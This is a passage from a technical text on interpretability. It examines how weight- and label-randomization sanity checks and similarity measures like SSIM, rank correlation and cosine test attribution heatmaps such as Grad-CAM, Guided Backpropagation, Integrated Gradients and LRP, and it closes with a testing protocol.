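In practice, researchers combine the two approaches. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking small components, such as neurons and heads, by attribution patching and then actually patching the top ones. For whole layers, which are fewer and respond less linearly, they suggest actual patching from the start. Patching the top-ranked components reveals which scores were inflated, but it misses important components whose scores were too low for them to be checked. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random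 subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be. This check uses no gradients, so it would also catch early components whose scores were too low because the backward signal had collapsed.

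## Randomizing late weights to test an attribution method

The randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed is the most direct way to check whether an explanation depends on late weights. Its results are easy to misread because they depend on the similarity measure used to compare heatmaps, and because even a faithful explanation should keep some features when the late layers change.

### The procedure and its results

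The test starts with a trained network, an image and a heatmap for the network's chosen class. Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, recompute the heatmap for the same image and class, and measure its similarity to the original. In the cascading version, they also randomize the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random. In the independent version, they randomize one layer and leave the others as trained, which isolates that layer's influence. They test the classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, randomizing it in 17 blocks, and also test small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

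A companion test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. A new network trains on the shuffled labels until it fits more than 95 percent of them, which it can do only by memorizing. An explanation that reflects a real relationship between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, so its signal passes through only a few layers. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps appeared not to change at all in the cascading test, even when the whole network was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks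 had been randomized, although the signs of the scores changed.

The result for Guided Backpropagation was partly due to a bug in the original implementation, which kept the heatmaps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Sixt and colleagues obtained different heatmaps and confirmed the bug. A correct implementation multiplies the signal by the early weights, so randomizing those weights should change the heatmaps. The finding about late layers still holds, because Sixt and colleagues' heatmaps also stayed the same when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16.

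Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images that closely resemble some of these heatmaps. Outlining the right object is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap depends on the model.

### What the similarity scores measure

Adebayo and colleagues used three kinds of score. Spearman's rank correlation asks whether two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order. The HOG score (histogram of oriented gradients) divides each heatmap into cells, records the directions of the edges in each cell, and correlates the two sets of records. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position. For patches $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $q$, it is

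$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2q}{C_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

averaged over all patches. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and depend on the range of the pixel values.

These constants matter because of how heatmaps are normalized. Adebayo and colleagues divide each heatmap so that its values lie between $-1$ and 1, and the usual $C_2$ for that range is 0.0036. Two unrelated patches with means near zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 have an SSIM of 0.02. If a few very bright pixels set the scale and the rest of the map has a standard deviation of 0.01, unrelated patches there have an SSIM of 0.95. A sparse heatmap can therefore appear insensitive to randomization simply because most of it is nearly blank. Binder and colleagues instead divide by a measure of the heatmap's average strength, which makes the result depend less on single pixels.

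Adebayo and colleagues checked their scores by comparing gradient heatmaps with random noise, and all the scores were close to zero. This check covers dense noise, but not sparse maps or maps that share the input's shape.

### Signs and the shape of the input

Gradient times input multiplies every score by the pixel value, so black pixels always get a score of zero. Suppose a fraction $p$ of an image's pixels is white and the rest is black, and multiply it by two completely unrelated random gradients. If one ignores the signs of the scores, the expected rank correlation between the two maps is

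$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}.$$

For a handwritten digit that covers a fifth of the image, the expected correlation between the two maps is 0.98 when signs are ignored. Both maps mark the background as irrelevant, and it covers so much of the image that their differences within the digit barely affect the correlation. If the signs are kept, the expected correlation is zero.

This explains much of the mixed result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers of Inception v3, the rank correlations for both methods stayed high if signs were ignored, but dropped to zero almost immediately if signs were kept. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the test should keep the signs because they are meaningful, and Integrated Gradients passes when they are kept.

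Keeping the signs creates another problem, because it can hide collapse. In a collapsed chain, random late weights still control the sign of the whole heatmap. If the sign flips for half of the images, the signed correlation is $+1$ for one half and $-1$ for the other, so the average is zero and a method that has lost everything except the sign would pass the test. To avoid both errors, one can compute the signed correlation for each image and take its absolute value before averaging.

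| Score, averaged over images | Fully collapsed chain with random sign | Digit times two unrelated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rank correlation of absolute scores | 1 | 0.98 |
| Absolute value of the signed rank correlation | 1 | below 0.1 |

Only the last score separates the two cases. Sixt and colleagues' use of inverted heatmaps serves the same purpose for SSIM.

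*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the explanation instead. It computes gradient times input for every label and removes a pixel from the chosen label's heatmap if the pixel scores more strongly for another label. The modified heatmaps changed much more than the originals when VGG-19's weights were randomized, and the shape of a digit disappeared from the heatmap for a network trained on randomized data.

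But a fully collapsed chain could also pass the test this way. The heatmaps for all labels would be multiples of one map, so the label with the largest multiple would win nearly every pixel. New random weights would probably give another label the largest multiple and leave the original label's heatmap blank. The similarity score would then drop to zero, even though late weights still had no influence on which pixels stood out.

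### Noise and what random layers preserve

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the weights, but argue against using the similarity scores to rank methods. In their experiments with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Guided Backpropagation and several relevance rules did worse than gradient methods on the randomization test but better on an occlusion test. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution scores in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how much the prediction dropped. It dropped substantially more when Guided Backpropagation or relevance propagation chose the regions than when plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did.

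*Playing the Network Backward* contains a similar reversal for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Gradients from the original network had a rank correlation near zero with those from a randomized network, compared with 0.45 for LRP-αβ. When the experimenters removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the average class score over the first 20 percent of removals was 8.08 for gradients and 6.97 for LRP-αβ (lower is better).

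One reason for the conflict is that noise does well on the test. Binder and colleagues prove that, among patches with given means and no negative covariance, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random numbers unrelated to the image would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they pass more easily. This weakens the evidence in favour of methods that pass, but it doesn't help a method whose heatmap stays the same when the weights are randomized.

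The other reason is that randomizing the late layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized everything above it with five seeds. Heatmaps from relevance propagation still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left the surface of a lake blank. A heatmap computed to explain only the sum of the activations at layer 12 looked similar, which suggests that much of the pattern was already present before the randomized layers.

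They support this with a theorem about large activations. Suppose a neuron with random Gaussian weights receives two groups of inputs, and every activation in the first group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac1K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}}\right),$$

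where the $n$ are the numbers of inputs in the groups. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 percent. If the small activations are a hundred times as numerous, it rises to 25 percent. Regions with large activations are thus likely to keep contributing strongly after randomization, whatever the new weights are. The theorem covers a single neuron, however, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison of signals from the largest and smallest activations did not support it as the main cause of similar heatmaps.

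Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. They split the heatmap into relevance that passed through the skip connection and relevance that passed through the randomized branch. Only the branch's part changed much, and it was the weaker of the two. A faithful explanation should change little in this case.

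These arguments justify moderate similarity, but not heatmaps that stay almost the same while the output changes completely. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 greatly changed DeepLIFT's ranking of the pixels but barely changed SplitLRP's, although the early layers were the same for both. The z+ rule also produces the same heatmap for two classes in one trained network, which has no randomized weights.

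The occlusion results aren't good evidence for the z+ rule either. Hiding the main object in a typical ImageNet photograph lowers the score of the correct class, so a method that outlines this object for every class would do well. A photograph of a cat next to a dog would be a better test, because hiding the dog should affect the cat and dog scores differently. Different removal tests also give conflicting results. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network from scratch. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly, and both were worse than choosing pixels at random.

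Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score is useful only for testing whether randomization has any effect. This limit is reasonable because, if two methods both respond to the new weights, the one with the lower similarity is not necessarily better.

### The choice of task and the order of layers

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that a method can fail the randomization test because of the images used. If every image contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their heatmaps will look alike. Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both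 differed visibly from a random network's heatmaps. In another example, which combined a picture of an espresso with a second picture, the relevant network's heatmaps covered only the espresso, while the other networks' heatmaps covered both pictures.

This test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation. It shows that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps depend at least partly on training. It doesn't test whether they depend on late weights, because networks trained for different tasks can also differ in their early layers. For example, the digit network's early filters may respond weakly to shapes, in which case its heatmap would favour the digit whatever the late layers did. One could test the late layers by training a single network with shared early layers and separate late layers for each task, then comparing the heatmaps for its two outputs.

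In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed two changes to address the problems of noise and layer order. One averages each explanation over several noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomizes the whole network in one step and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs neither a layer order nor a similarity score. Averaging can make a comparison of late layers fairer, though it also changes the explanation. Randomizing the whole network cannot show whether a method ignores late layers, because any change in the explanation could come from randomizing the early ones.

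### Comparing paths instead of heatmaps

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the calculations behind two heatmaps instead of the heatmaps. It describes a backward pass as a random walk that starts at the chosen output and moves down one layer at each step. For gradients, the probability of moving to each input of a neuron is proportional to the absolute weight. For LRP-αβ, the walk first selects positive or negative contributions with equal probability, then selects an input in proportion to its contribution. The walk ends early if it reaches an inactive neuron. A pixel's score is the sum of the paths that end there, with the appropriate signs and sizes.

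A trained and a randomized network define two probability distributions, $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$, over the same set of paths $\zeta$. The Hellinger distance between them is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. The sum runs over an enormous number of paths, but it factorizes along the layers, so a single backward pass computes it exactly.

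In the cascading test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized, then levelled off near the value for two independently randomized networks, mostly between 0.94 and 0.97. That value stayed below 1 because some walks end early at the same inactive neurons in both networks.

The heatmaps changed less. The table gives their average similarity to the originals over 565 images, after all convolutional and linear layers were randomized. Each cell lists the rank correlation of absolute scores, then the HOG correlation.

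| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| LRP-ε (basic rule) | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| LRP-αβ ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$) | 0.299 / 0.535 | 0.217 / 0.344 | 0.454 / 0.469 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 / 0.868 | constant map | 0.131 / 0.867 |

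The highest rank correlations were 0.341 for LRP-ε on VGG-16 and 0.454 for LRP-αβ on ViT-B/16. Some of the ViT-B/16 correlation may come from its embeddings, normalization layers and query, key and value matrices, which kept their trained parameters.

Multiplication by the input probably accounts for much of the 0.341 correlation. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε is nearly the same as gradient times input, and the plain gradient in the same network had a correlation of only 0.013. KernelSHAP shows how misleading the HOG score can be. It hides groups of neighbouring pixels and reruns the network, so its attributions depend on every layer. But it derives the groups from the edges in the image, and these edges alone produce a correlation of 0.87.

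*Playing the Network Backward* also tests whether the images whose paths changed most were the ones whose heatmaps changed most. When only part of each network was randomized, the rank correlation between the two changes across images stayed between −0.19 and 0.19. The paper concludes that the path distribution responds to the random weights even where the heatmap does not, and that the step from paths to heatmap removes this sensitivity.

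That step includes the whole matrix product, so this result does not rule out collapse. Suppose two late neurons, $a$ and $b$, each pass 60 percent of their relevance to one pixel and 40 percent to another. If the trained network always uses $a$ and the randomized network always uses $b$, the two path distributions do not overlap and $H = 1$. The heatmaps are still identical, because the early layers send every signal in the same direction. A jump at the first randomized layer is almost inevitable, because that layer is one of the steps in each path.

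The distance also approaches its maximum quickly in deep networks. If the choices in two networks have an overlap of 0.9 at every step, the overlap of the complete paths after 32 steps is 0.03, which gives a distance of 0.98. For LRP-αβ on VGG-16, the distance was 1.000 between two images of the same class in the same trained network, so a distance of 1.000 after randomization is uninformative. The distance doesn't account for how much weight the method gives to each path. It is sensitive to changes in routing, but it can't show whether those changes reach the early layers in a form that could affect the heatmap.

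### Why cosine similarity misleads for smooth maps

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows that cosine similarity can stay high when an explanation changes greatly. The model is a small vision transformer for medical images with a built-in explanation that assigns a positive share of the evidence to each of 196 image patches. Angelakis compared the explanations for four images from each of seven datasets before and after randomizing all of the model's weights. The rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10 percent of patches had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which by itself would suggest that the explanations were almost completely insensitive to the weights.

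The cosine is high because both maps are positive and fairly even. For two unrelated non-negative maps with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the cosine is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + (s/\mu)^2} .$$

If the patches typically differ from the mean by 20 percent, the cosine between two unrelated maps is 0.96. Subtracting the mean from each map turns the cosine into an ordinary correlation, which is near zero for unrelated maps. Integrated Gradients, which has scores of both signs, had a cosine of 0.628 in the same test, but the gap between 0.963 and 0.628 is weak evidence of which explanation depends more on the weights.

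Any method with non-negative scores, including attention rollout and the z+ rule, can produce the same illusion. Cosine similarity convergence (CSC) mostly avoids it at the start of the backward pass because it uses random signals with mean zero, so unrelated signals begin with a cosine near zero.

### A protocol for testing a model

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these tests. It needs access to the weights and the backward pass, but no retraining. It should run in single precision or better so that rounding does not add to the information loss.

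1. **Inject random signals.** Run the model on a real input and keep its activations. Send two random signals back from a late layer $k$, as in CSC, using the attribution method's own rule. In a language model, the signals should cover all token positions. Save both signals at every layer below $k$.

2. **Plot the cosine by depth.** At each layer, take the absolute cosine between the two signals and average it over pairs and inputs. Compare it with the typical value for unrelated vectors, about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A curve that climbs toward 1 shows where the method loses the differences between signals from layer $k$. For images, stop at the first hidden layer, because having only three colour channels inflates the cosine at the input. Repeat the measurement for several values of $k$.

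3. **Compare two real outputs.** Choose two plausible next words, or two classes that both appear in one image. Compute an explanation for each, subtract its mean, and take the absolute value of the correlation between the two. Then hide parts of the input and rerun the model to see whether the two outputs depend on different parts. If they don't, similar explanations may be correct.

4. **Randomize one late layer at a time.** Shuffling a layer's trained weights keeps their overall scale, so the later activations are less likely to explode or vanish. Recompute the explanation, restore the layer and move on to the next. Use several shuffles per layer, and score the change for each input as in step 3 before averaging. Record how much the model's output scores change as well, since an explanation should barely react to a layer that barely affects the output. If the method multiplies by the input,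 repeat the comparison without that multiplication.

5. **Measure the noise.** Leave the weights alone, add very slight noise to the input, and compare the new explanation with the original. If the similarity drops as far as it did in step 4, that drop is no evidence that the explanation depends on the randomized layer.

The results help locate a fault. If random signals converge and the explanations for different outputs are also nearly identical, collapse is the likely cause. If random signals stay apart but the two real outputs get the same explanation, the signals that the trained late layers send to layer $k$ may already be alike, so those should be checked next. If those signals differ and remain different down to the input, the loss happens at the end, when the method adds up the entries for each token or pixel, takes absolute values or multiplies by the input.
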